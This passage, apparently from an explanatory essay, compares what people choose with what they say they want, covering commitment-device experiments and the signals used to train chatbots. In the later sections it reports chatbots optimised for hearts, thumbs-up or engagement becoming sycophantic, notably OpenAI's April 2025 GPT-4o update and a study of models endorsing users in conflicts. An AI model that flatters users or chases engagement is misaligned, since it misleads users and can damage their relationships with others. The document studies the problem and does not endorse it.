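Suppose β is 0.7, and an evening of videos gives the viewer 10 units of pleasure that night and 12 units of tiredness the next day. A day earlier, both are in the future, so the evening is worth 0.7 × (10 − 12) = −1.4 to her, and she would give up as much as 1.4 units to block it. By the evening she has learned nothing new, but now she discounts only the tiredness, so the videos are worth 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6 and she watches them.

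The two views conflict only if watching the videos would leave her between 10 and about 14.3 worse off tomorrow. Below that range, she would plan to watch them and do so, and above it she would refuse even in the evening.

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a different account in 2001, in which the effort of resisting temptation leaves a person worse off. Suppose an evening with a book is worth 5 to someone and an evening of videos is worth 3, but the effort of ignoring the videos takes away 1.5. With both available, she reads but ends up with 3.5, instead of the 5 she would get if her phone were locked in a drawer. She would therefore give up as much as 1.5 to remove the videos as an option, even though she would not have watched them.

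A present-biased person who was sure she would resist would pay nothing for the lock, so it helps to ask buyers what they would have done without it. Their answers also affect how to judge the result, because a lock that saves someone effort can make her better off without changing her viewing log.

### Four field experiments

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, offered 710 current and former clients of a Philippine bank an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or savings goal the client chose. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account in which they deposited money for six months. Smokers who then passed a nicotine test got their money back, and the others' money went to charity. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, let 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India choose between guaranteed payments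 and payments that depended on being sober.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, some of whom were given an app for setting daily limits on their phone use. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override it immediately. The table combines the results with figures on take-up and follow-through from the review of earlier experiments in *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018).

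| Commitment | Take-up | Average effect | What happened to those who took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings (Ashraf and colleagues) | 28% | Savings 81% higher | Half made no deposit after the first |
| Smoking deposit (Giné and colleagues) | 11% | 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test | 66% failed and lost their money |
| Sobriety payments (Schilbach) | 49% when free, 32% when costly | Less daytime drinking, savings 50% higher | 63% passed the alcohol test |
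| Phone limits (Allcott and colleagues) | 78% | 22 minutes a day less on six apps (16%) | They kept using limits into the final weeks |

The smoking result is more impressive than 3 points suggests. If the offer affected only the 11 per cent who signed up, about 27 of every 100 signers passed the test because of it. Only 34 of every 100 passed at all, so most of the successes were due to the deposit. The effect was still there in surprise tests at 12 months, when the smokers no longer had money at stake. (Karlan was president of stickK.com, a website offering commitment contracts, as Giné and colleagues disclose.)

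The rickshaw drivers drank less during the day but no less overall. Their choices are good evidence that they wanted to be sober during the day, but weaker evidence that they wanted to drink less. They also saved more, with no clear increase in work or earnings.

Demand for the phone limits was widespread but not intense. On average, people would give up $4.20 for three weeks of access, close to the $5 a month that the viewer from the first section says she would pay. The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, so this comes to about 55 cents for each hour avoided. The researchers recruited volunteers through advertisements early in the pandemic and guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time. They expect that simply offering the limits would have had a smaller effect.

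Allcott and colleagues also estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, which Brookings' *Digital addiction* rounds to about one third. This is nearly twice the reduction they measured, because their model assumes that using an app today increases the desire to use it tomorrow. The researchers found direct evidence of such a habit when they paid people 2.50 dollars for each hour of use they cut. People used the apps 56 minutes a day less while the payments lasted, and 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after they stopped. But the 31 per cent estimate also depends on assumptions about how habits fade over longer periods.

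People sometimes want a commitment device to restrain someone other than their future selves. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, married women with little bargaining power spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered a locked account of their own. Some of them may have wanted to keep the money from their husbands.

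### Paying to go to the gym less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, found a more general problem among 1,248 members of an American gym. Each member chose between a guaranteed 80 dollars and 80 dollars only if she visited at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment makes sense only for someone who wants an incentive to exercise, and 49 per cent chose it. But members also chose between a guaranteed 80 dollars and 80 dollars only if they visited 11 times or fewer, and 31 per cent chose the conditional payment.

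A few people might have had a reason to exercise less, but nobody has a reason to commit to exercising both more and less. Yet 43 per cent of those who took the contract for more visits also took the one for fewer. They were more likely than other members to take the contract for fewer visits, so the overlap was not a coincidence. Few participants failed the attention checks, and their forecasts of how likely they were to meet each condition show that they had not simply misread one contract as the other.

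Carrera and colleagues suggest two explanations. Some people may like saying yes, or may trust that a researcher would offer them only something worthwhile. Others may misjudge what a complicated contract is worth. Such errors inflate the apparent demand for anything that few people want. If 5 per cent of people want a contract and everyone picks the wrong option 10 per cent of the time, 14 per cent will take it, more than two thirds of them by mistake.

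The researchers also showed some members their past attendance and told them that earlier participants had overestimated their future visits. This made members' forecasts more realistic but reduced take-up of the contracts for more visits by 8 percentage points. If people had taken the contracts because they knew they lacked self-control, one might expect this information to increase demand.

Allcott and colleagues reply that the phone limits they offered are less open to this criticism, because people kept choosing them for 12 weeks and those who used them more also reported more trouble controlling their phone use. This is a good reply, even though the surveys had encouraged people to set limits, because repeated choices are much stronger evidence than agreeing once to an unfamiliar contract.

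### Too little commitment, or none

A person buys a lock only if she expects to need it. Suppose the viewer's true β is 0.7, but she believes that tomorrow evening it will be 0.9. She then expects the videos to be worth 10 − 0.9 × 12 = −0.8 to her, so she thinks she will refuse them without help. She pays nothing for a lock, and then gives in. She doesn't want the lock because she doesn't know about the conflict.

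If she believes β will be 0.8, she expects a temptation worth 0.4, and may decide that an immediate fine of 1 will stop her. But the temptation turns out to be worth 1.6, so she watches the videos and pays the fine. She would have been better off with no commitment or with a fine of 2.

John found a similar pattern in the Philippines, where she offered a savings account with regular instalments to a random half of 913 people on low incomes. Clients chose the penalty they would pay to charity if they fell behind. Of those who received the offer, 27 per cent signed up. On average, the offer raised bank savings by 429 pesos, about three days' wages, compared with a control group. But 55 per cent of those who signed up defaulted, which cost them 150 to 300 pesos each.

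Most clients either stopped right after the opening deposit or completed the whole plan. Bad luck does not easily explain this pattern, because it should have interrupted savings plans at every stage. People who seemed more aware of their present bias were less likely to sign up, and when they did, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less. John considers other explanations, including over-optimism about income and pressure from the marketers. People who failed to complete a plan were not necessarily worse off for trying, but those who stopped at once got little benefit in return for the penalty they paid.

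Someone who fully understands her present bias may also refuse a commitment because she values flexibility. Suppose that some evenings are free: the videos still give the viewer 10 but do her no harm the next day, perhaps because she has the day off. A day ahead, she values a lock at 1.4 on an ordinary evening and at −0.7 × 10 = −7 on a free one. If she can't tell in advance which kind an evening will be, she will want the lock only if fewer than one evening in six is free.

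### A better procedure

1. Offer opposite commitments in the same format, such as a limit on viewing and a penalty for viewing too little. If many people take both, the demand for either is partly noise or pressure. Dropping those people from the data is not enough, because others may have taken only one contract by mistake. Carrera and colleagues found that even members who took only the contract for more visits did not put a higher price on changing their behaviour.
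2. Elicit a price for an incentive, and allow it to be lower than what the person expects to earn.
3. Ask people to predict their behaviour, then record what they do. The gym members forecast 11.5 visits without any incentive but made 7.2. Carrera and colleagues did not pay for accurate forecasts, because someone who wanted to exercise more could have named a high number to give herself a reason to reach it.
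4. Offer the commitment again once people have lived with it, and ask whether they want protection from themselves or from somebody else.

For the second step, suppose a gym member expects to make 8 visits if she earns 2 dollars a visit, and 9 if she earns 3. If she doesn't want to change her habits, the higher rate is worth about 8.50 dollars to her. She gets an extra dollar for each of the 8 visits she would make anyway, and gains about 50 cents from the ninth after allowing for the effort. If she would give up 11.50 dollars for the higher rate, the other 3 dollars are the value she puts on getting herself to make one more visit.

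Carrera and colleagues used this method to estimate that members valued an extra visit at between $1.78 and $3.00 on average. The lower figure leaves out the first dollar of incentive, which people seemed to overvalue even when they expected it to have no effect on them. Above the first dollar, those who expected no change in their behaviour valued a change at about zero, as they should if the method works. A price can be too high or too low, so errors tend to cancel out across a group. They remain in each person's valuation, and about a third of those valuations were negative, so the method can't show how much a particular viewer wants to be stopped.

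### Does the planning self deserve priority?

Even a perfect measure of the conflict would not show which side to take. Carrera and colleagues estimate that members who took the 12-visit contract lost an average of $18.69 each, partly because many missed the target and forfeited the $80. But they calculated this loss using each member's long-run view as the standard of what is good for her, a standard they acknowledge economists dispute.

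One argument for the long-run view is that it treats all days equally. From Monday to Wednesday, the viewer gives Thursday's pleasure and Friday's tiredness equal weight. She favours Thursday only on Thursday evening. Another is that if she gives in, she suffers for it on Friday, when it is too late for her to object.

But it is easy for the viewer to be strict about Thursday evening on Monday, when she doesn't have to resist anything. If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, she may overlook how much effort resisting will take. By Thursday she may also know something she could not have known on Monday, such as that she has had a terrible day and needs to laugh. Bernheim and Rangel's worry that a choice made far in advance may be too abstract also applies here.

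The planner can also be wrong about the pleasure. Suppose the videos give her 10 units of pleasure tonight and leave her only 9 units worse off tomorrow, so a well-informed planner would let herself watch. If at breakfast she expects only 7 units of pleasure, she will pay to block videos that would be good for her by her own long-run standard.

If the viewer accurately forecasts both the pleasure and the tiredness but still wants to watch more in the evening than she planned, her plan deserves more weight, because she counts the tiredness in full when she plans but not in the evening. That is a reason to offer her a limit, but not to impose one she never asked for. Her plan deserves still more weight if she renews the limit month after month, including after evenings when it stopped her, since she then knows what she gives up. If she sets a limit every Sunday and cancels it every Monday,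 her behaviour is evidence that she is conflicted, but not of how to resolve the conflict.

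## Finding out what evidence an AI system was trained on

A video company could train a program on the viewer's 90 minutes, on her rating of 3 out of 10 or on the limit she renews every month, and in each case truthfully say that the program had learned from her preferences. The phrase is even vaguer for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because developers train them on several kinds of signal at once. Some signals record what users do, others record what paid workers say, and a few involve no human judgment of the reply. An auditor has to examine each signal separately to work out what a system has learned to pursue.

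### Five questions about each signal

1. Who judged? Users, paid workers, the developer's staff and other AI models may look for different things in a reply.
2. What did they compare? Someone who saw only one reply has not shown that she would choose it over another.
3. How soon after use did they judge? A reader can tell at once whether advice is polite, but it may take her weeks to find out whether it was good.
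4. What was at stake for them? A user who follows bad medical advice may become ill, while a worker who rates it highly does not.
5. What did the developer optimise? A signal may train the system, help the developer choose between finished versions, or only appear on a dashboard.

A signal often enters training through a reward model, a second program that developers train to predict the signal for any reply. They then adjust the chatbot until its replies get high predicted scores, so it is optimised for the reward model's predictions, including their errors. If there are several reward models, the result also depends on how much weight the developer gives each one.

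The table applies the questions to seven common signals. The last column uses the kinds of evidence from the first section.

| Signal | Who judges | What they compare | When, and with what at stake | What developers usually optimise | Closest kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | A paid writer or another model | Nothing | Before any use; the writer's pay | Similarity to the demonstrated reply | Answer, or none if a model wrote it |
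| Paid comparisons | A paid worker | Two or more replies to one prompt | On reading; the worker's pay | A score that predicts the worker's pick | Answer |
| Thumbs and hearts | The few users who click | Nothing | Soon after reading; nothing depends on the click | The predicted chance of a good reaction | Answer |
| A/B tests | Two random groups of users | Each group sees one version | Over days; the users' own time | Which version the developer releases | Choice or answer, depending on the measure |
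| Usage logs | The user, by what she does | Carrying on or doing something else | Minutes to weeks; her own time | The predicted chance that she carries on | Choice |
| Written principles | A model applying the developer's text | Usually two replies | Before any use; nothing | Agreement with the text | None from users; at best a considered judgment by the authors |
| Automatic checks | A program | A reply and a known answer or test | Before any use; nothing | The share of tests passed | None |

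Some entries depend on how the developer collected the signal. A demonstration is closer to a considered judgment if an expert had time to research and revise it, whereas a recording of somebody driving her own car records her choices. In an A/B test, each user sees only one version of the product, so the test can show that people send more messages to version B, but not that anyone who had tried both would pick B.

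### Paid comparisons

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to tell her brother that she can't lend him money. A paid worker reads her question and two replies, and clicks on the one he thinks is better. He will never send the message or face the brother, so his click is a stated judgment about what would suit someone else. If it reveals a preference of his own, it may only be to meet the company's guidelines and get paid.

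Reward modelling nevertheless usually treats such clicks as economists treat purchases. It uses the logit formula from the section on identification, with the noise set to 1. If reply A scores one point more than reply B, the predicted chance that a worker picks A is then 73 per cent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers have extended this model of slightly noisy rational choice from people's actions to direct comparisons. The extension hides disagreement among workers, because the formula gives the same one-point gap whether 73 per cent of them always pick A and the rest always pick B, or every worker leans mildly towards A.

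What a worker's choice shows also depends on the wording of the task. A worker asked which reply is less harmful may pick one that he finds dull and would never want himself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that developers commonly confuse judgments about a particular standard, such as harmlessness, with preferences that take everything into account. An auditor should therefore ask what instructions the workers received and how many comparisons they made.

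### Hearts, thumbs and longer conversations

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) argue that paid workers' judgments may not reflect what ordinary users care about. They instead trained a reward model on "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. Users attach a heart to about one message in a thousand. A reply without a heart counts as a zero in the training data, even if the user was happy with it.

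The reward model was good at its task. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in the second week, though people who like the product may simply do more of both.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot. The training for all three gave a weight of 0.7 to helpfulness and 0.3 to safety, both as predicted by reward models based on paid workers' comparisons. For two versions, it also gave a weight to hearts, 0.1 for one and 0.3 for the other. In an A/B test, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7 per cent with the smaller weight and 28 per cent with the larger. At one heart per thousand messages, a 28 per cent rise is about three extra hearts per ten thousand messages. The replies became more cheerful, but their scores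 for helpfulness and safety fell. Pushing too hard for hearts also made replies repeatedly end with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Users gave hearts mostly in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, often to say goodbye. Hearts are therefore much better evidence of what prompts users to give one than of how satisfied most users are. Justified refusals also score poorly because users rarely give them hearts. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their score, used alone, would give too much weight to a positive tone.

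*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later report, gives an unusually full account of how Meta trained and tested 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid workers ranked replies by how engaging they were and rewrote poor ones. Separate reward models predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes. The researchers found users' signals noisy, so they relied mainly on the workers' rankings and used these two predictions to help select training examples. They then compared versions in week-long A/B tests.

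The goal throughout was engagement. The tests measured its breadth, meaning how regularly people used the characters, and its depth, meaning how heavily active users used them. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by up to 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. The report describes depth only as an "aggregate engagement measure", which could be messages, minutes or something else. Whatever the unit, the model by Kleinberg and colleagues shows why users could be either better or worse off after such a rise.

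The twelfth version was the exception, and it shows what can happen when developers optimise a prediction too hard. On prompts from users, the reward model favoured its replies over the previous version's 70.7 per cent of the time, above the usual 50 to 65 per cent. On prompts from Meta's internal testing, it favoured them only 43.7 per cent of the time. When real users tried this version, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues now treat a figure above 65 per cent as a warning. This protects them from a reward model that predicts engagement badly, but it would not help if engagement itself were the wrong goal.

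### Feeds that add surveys to clicks

Many recommender systems rely mainly on engagement, but some platforms also ask people what they thought of the content. In 2021 YouTube's Cristos Goodrow wrote that the company surveys viewers about videos they have watched and counts only those rated four or five stars as time well spent. Since few people answer, a model predicts what everyone else would have said.

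An auditor should treat such a feed as using two signals, what viewers choose to watch and how they answer surveys. For most viewers, the survey answer is predicted from other people's answers, and the people who fill in surveys may be unusual. The weight given to each signal also matters, because a platform can truthfully say that it uses surveys even if they almost never change which video comes next. The Twitter audit described earlier, in which users said which tweets they wanted, suggests that this weight can make a large difference to how much anger a feed contains.

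### Written principles, automatic checks and what developers disclose

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, calls its equivalent a constitution. One way to use such a document in training is to show a model two replies and a principle from the document, and have it pick the reply that fits the principle better. The model's choices then replace those of a paid worker.

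In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) cite an early principle that has the model pick the reply "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience". The model predicts how that audience would react, so nobody from it has to judge the replies. The principle may be its writers' considered judgment of how an AI system should behave, but it doesn't show what users value.

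Automatic checks work well when a reply is clearly right or wrong. A program can compare the answer to a sum with the correct one, or run code against a set of tests. These checks record nothing about preferences, although somebody had to decide what to test. The tests can also miss problems, such as code that works but is impossible for a colleague to read.

Developers name many of these signals but say little about how they combine them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reward signals for whether replies are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. OpenAI says the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, but does not publish the weights.

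In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a document about the model's training and safety, Anthropic says that workers hired through outside platforms select preferred responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. It also says that the later stages of training aim to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution. An outsider can tell from this that training uses both paid workers' judgments and written principles, but not what question the workers answered or which source took priority when the two conflicted.

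### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to flatter users or agree with them too readily. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

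OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its longer account of 2 May, it said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

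An example with invented scores shows how a useful extra signal can do this. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering one scores 6 and 8. If thumbs count half as much as the primary signal, the honest reply wins, 10.5 to 10. If they count equally, the flattering reply wins, 14 to 13, even though both reward models still give each reply the same scores.

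OpenAI's checks before the release were not independent enough of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had caused the trouble. Its A/B tests use these ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a model that had learned to earn a thumbs-up was likely to do well on them. Its other evaluations looked good, but none that could affect a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who had spent longer with the model, felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

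OpenAI presented the thumbs data explanation as an early assessment and never said how much each change contributed, though accounts of the episode often focus on the thumbs data. The company promised to test for sycophancy, to block releases over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics are good, and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Asking users later should help, since the appeal of friendliness shrank over a month in the trial of relationship-seeking AI, but a user may remain satisfied for years with advice that lost her a friend.

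### Flattering advice

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of harm in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama. On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of prompts came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models took their side in 51 per cent of cases.

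The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

| Outcome in the live conversations | Difference with the endorsing chatbot |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
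| Intention to use the chatbot again | 13% higher |

The participants also trusted the endorsing chatbot more and rated its replies as better. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in conflicts where the forum had judged the writer to be wrong, and the effects on their judgment were larger. Telling them that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but did not make it less persuasive.

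The experiments show that the same replies can earn higher ratings and make people less willing to apologise. A rating collected at the end of a conversation measures the first effect but not the second, which partly affects someone outside the conversation. Developers who train on such ratings may therefore reward harmful replies. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already, but they did not train a model on their participants' ratings, so their evidence that training has this effect is indirect.

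The study also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The imagined conflicts avoid that problem, but participants had no relationship to lose in them. The results on how often models flatter apply to the 11 models tested, and newer models may behave differently.

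### What people reward when they rate replies

PRISM is a public dataset of people's conversations with 21 language models, collected in late 2023. Participants said how important qualities such as factuality and safety were to them in an AI system. They then wrote opening messages and rated up to four models' replies to each one from 1 to 100. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, a working paper by Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), compared the stated priorities of 1,396 participants with their ratings of 29,347 replies.

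They measured features of each text by computer, such as its length and the number of cautious phrases. Seven features were meant to represent qualities in the survey, and five were things the survey had not mentioned. The table shows how the rating changed when a feature was one standard deviation higher. It compares replies to the same message and controls for the other features and for which model wrote the reply.

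| Feature | Quality it stands for | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Not in the survey | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the user's message | Helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | Not in the survey | +1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as cut-off text | Fluency | +1.58 |
| Cautious phrases | Safety | +0.05 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | Not in the survey | −2.14 |

Features that the survey didn't ask about were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the seven that represented its questions. Half of the replies had 57 words or fewer, so longer ones may often have been more informative, and participants did perceive them as more factual. The association therefore doesn't prove that people like padding. But a reward model trained on such data could learn that longer is better and apply that rule to replies of 600 words. Nie and colleagues try to prevent this by filtering their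 comparisons for differences in length and in the number of emojis.

Participants who cared more about a quality did not, on average, give more weight to the text feature used to measure it. This doesn't show that they didn't know what they wanted, because some of these features are poor measures, such as counting cautious phrases to measure safety. When quality was measured better, by how other participants perceived the models, people who put a quality first gave relatively higher ratings to models seen as strong on it. Specific requests were also informative, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

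Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two replies a person would rate higher. A model that treated everyone alike was right 65.8 per cent of the time. Adding information about the person, such as her priorities, her comments or her other ratings, improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model that still treated everyone alike gained 1.11 points. People differed consistently in how much they valued length, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate her taste well. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, by contrast, 13 choices between lotteries were enough to improve predictions by 9 points. The PRISM result therefore casts doubt on personalisation based on a handful of chats, but not on personalisation in general.

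Even in conversations about values, people may rate replies on other grounds. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined PRISM conversations on participants' values or on controversial subjects, using a language model to sort the reasons people gave in their written comments. Only 11.4 per cent of comments named agreement with the person's values, against 55.7 per cent for helpfulness and 29.5 per cent for factuality. The share naming values did not rise steadily as the values expressed in the two replies grew further apart, although it was higher for the least similar quarter of pairs (10.4 per cent) than for the most similar (5.7 per cent).

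The 11.4 per cent figure shows that a developer can't assume a preferred reply expresses the rater's values, but it doesn't measure how much values matter, because people can be influenced by a value without mentioning it. Yao and colleagues would instead ask people to rank the values at stake in a particular situation and then write a response. General questionnaires are a poor substitute. In the researchers' data from four Asian countries, people's answers to a standard values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete case only about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

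Comparing two replies also leaves out conditions that people can easily state. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read what 1,500 PRISM participants wrote when invited to instruct an AI system in their own words. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some people meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views included. Others distinguished between what the AI should do by default and what it should do on request, which nobody can express by picking one of two replies. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also take the fact that models still invent facts, even though users want accuracy, as a sign that current methods fail to identify preferences. That inference is weak, because developers may know that users want accuracy and still find it hard to achieve.

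### Should an AI system aim at preferences at all?

Better data would not satisfy Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose objection is to the target. They attack four assumptions that they find throughout work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values:

- People act, more or less, to satisfy their preferences, and a single numerical scale can represent those preferences.
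- A rational agent maximises expected utility, the average of the utilities of possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and AI systems should do so too.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy her preferences.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their preferences added together.

They dispute the first assumption, arguing that systematic errors can hide people's preferences, a problem discussed in the section on identification. In the extreme case, the same behaviour could come from someone who pursues what she wants or from someone with the opposite preferences who perversely acts against them. A single scale also leaves out people's reasons. A woman may refuse to trade her honesty for any amount of money, or be unable to rank a career against a family, and a score for each option would not show this.

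They reject the second assumption partly because expected utility theory, like the consistency test for purchases, doesn't distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. Preferences also change and depend on the situation, so it is unclear what it would mean to satisfy one person's preferences. Adding up many people's preferences hides their disagreements, and the total may not reflect what is good for them or what they would accept as fair.

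Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, rather than satisfy preferences, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. If a student always prefers the answer to a hint, a system that satisfies her preferences gives her the answer, while one that follows the standards of a good tutor helps her work it out. The GPT-4o update would also have failed by such standards, however many thumbs-up ratings it received, because it fueled users' anger and a good adviser doesn't do that.

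The proposal works best for roles that people already understand. A general chatbot may be a tutor, an editor and a confidant within an hour, and people disagree about whether it should be a confidant at all. People would also have to say what they want in order to negotiate standards, so the proposal still needs evidence about their preferences before the standards are set. If nobody collects that evidence, the standards are likely to be those of the company's staff.

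Written standards are not enough either. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update. User feedback probably helped cause the fault, but it may also have helped reveal it, since it was among the signals OpenAI was watching in the two days before it decided to withdraw the update. OpenAI still considers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

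Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning a reward from people's preferences for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other on a single scale. Limiting it to such tasks seems sensible. A reader can judge at once whether a summary is clear or too long, so comparisons and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings are good evidence about summaries. The woman who asked how to refuse her brother a loan can judge the tone of a reply just as quickly, but whether the advice was good depends on what happened after she sent the message. To find that out, a developer has to ask her again a few weeks later, and perhaps ask her brother too.

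## Combining sources that disagree

If a developer asks the woman about her brother a few weeks later, her answer may contradict the rating she gave at the time. Before combining the two, the developer has to know what kind of disagreement it is. Suppose two logs of the same evening show that the viewer from the first section watched for 84 and 96 minutes. Both logs measure the same quantity, so the developer can combine them statistically. If the second log's typical error is twice as large, the standard method gives the first log four times the weight, and the best estimate is 86.4 minutes. The developer can't do this with the 90 minutes she usually watches and the 30 she says she wants, because they are different quantities and their average of 60 minutes wouldn't estimate either one.

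If the records contained no errors, the two logs would agree, but the viewer would still watch for 90 minutes and want to watch for 30. Someone has to decide which source has more authority, because a statistical method can't determine that.

### Pooling surveys and real choices

Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa developed a way to estimate travelers' trade-offs from surveys and real choices together. Real journeys show what people do with their own time and money, but cost and travel time often rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A survey can vary them independently and include services that don't exist yet, but people may not do what they say.

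1. Assume that people trade time against money at the same rate in both sources.
2. Let every survey coefficient equal the market coefficient multiplied by one common factor, μ, because the two sources may contain different amounts of noise.
3. Give each source its own constants for the general appeal of each option, since a survey may make people too favourable to trains.
4. Find the values that fit both sources best, then forecast with the market's constants and scale.

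Suppose the two sources, analysed separately, give these results.

| | Cost, per dollar | Time, per minute | Value of a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −0.30 | −0.06 | 0.20 dollars |
| Market | −0.15 | −0.03 | 0.20 dollars |

Both survey coefficients are twice the market ones, so μ is 2 and the sources differ only in scale. The analyst can pool them, but the scale still matters for forecasts. If two routes are equally popular and one becomes 2 dollars cheaper, its predicted share rises from 50 per cent to 65 with the survey coefficients and to 57 with the market ones. If the survey's time coefficient had been −0.15, a minute would be worth 50 cents in the survey and 20 in the market. No single scale factor could then reconcile the sources, and the analyst would have to explain the conflict.

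The trade-offs estimated from people's choices never exactly match those estimated from their stated preferences, so analysts use the Swait-Louviere test to check whether forcing the trade-offs to be equal makes the model fit much worse. According to SurveyEngine's *RP/SP joint estimation in Apollo*, a significant result means analysts can't combine the two datasets.

In *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada applied the method to a Japanese railway that wanted to put better carriages on more of its trains. Business travellers' actual journeys implied that they valued an hour at about 1,500 yen, while the survey implied 400 and the pooled estimate was 560. The model forecast that running 13 upgraded trains a day would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5 to 77.4 per cent.

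The value of an hour differs almost fourfold between the sources, which casts doubt on the pooling. The published fit statistics give a Swait-Louviere result of about 14, above the 5 per cent significance threshold of 7.8. The test may reject pooling too often, because it treats several answers from one traveller as independent. Hensher, Rose and Greene (2007), in *Combining RP and SP data*, compare a popular shortcut for joint estimation with a model that allows for repeated answers, and warn of biases in the shortcut. The two values of time are also imprecise, since neither source alone showed a significant effect of the time business travellers spent on the main part of the journey. The model's almost exact match to the existing number of rail passengers is no evidence for the pooling, because the market constants guarantee a close match.

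### Calibrating hypothetical answers

Hypothetical bias is easier to correct if it is regular. Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*, therefore treat hypothetical answers as predictors of real choices, without assuming that people will do what they say. In a laboratory experiment, one group made real choices about buying 189 snacks, and other groups answered hypothetical questions about the same snacks. Raising the price from 25 to 75 cents reduced real purchases by 7.5 percentage points. The hypothetical answers implied a fall of 15.9 points, and a cheap-talk script increased the error, with an implied fall of 18.8 points.

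The researchers then imitated a market by keeping the real sales data for each snack at only one price, with popular snacks more likely to have the higher price. Simply comparing expensive and cheap snacks now showed a fall of only 2.5 points, because the expensive ones were more popular to begin with. The researchers then fitted a line relating hypothetical to real purchases across the snacks, and used it to convert people's answers at both prices into predicted sales. A 10-point change in what people said they would buy became a 5-point change in predicted sales. This gave an estimated fall of 7.9 points, close to the true figure.

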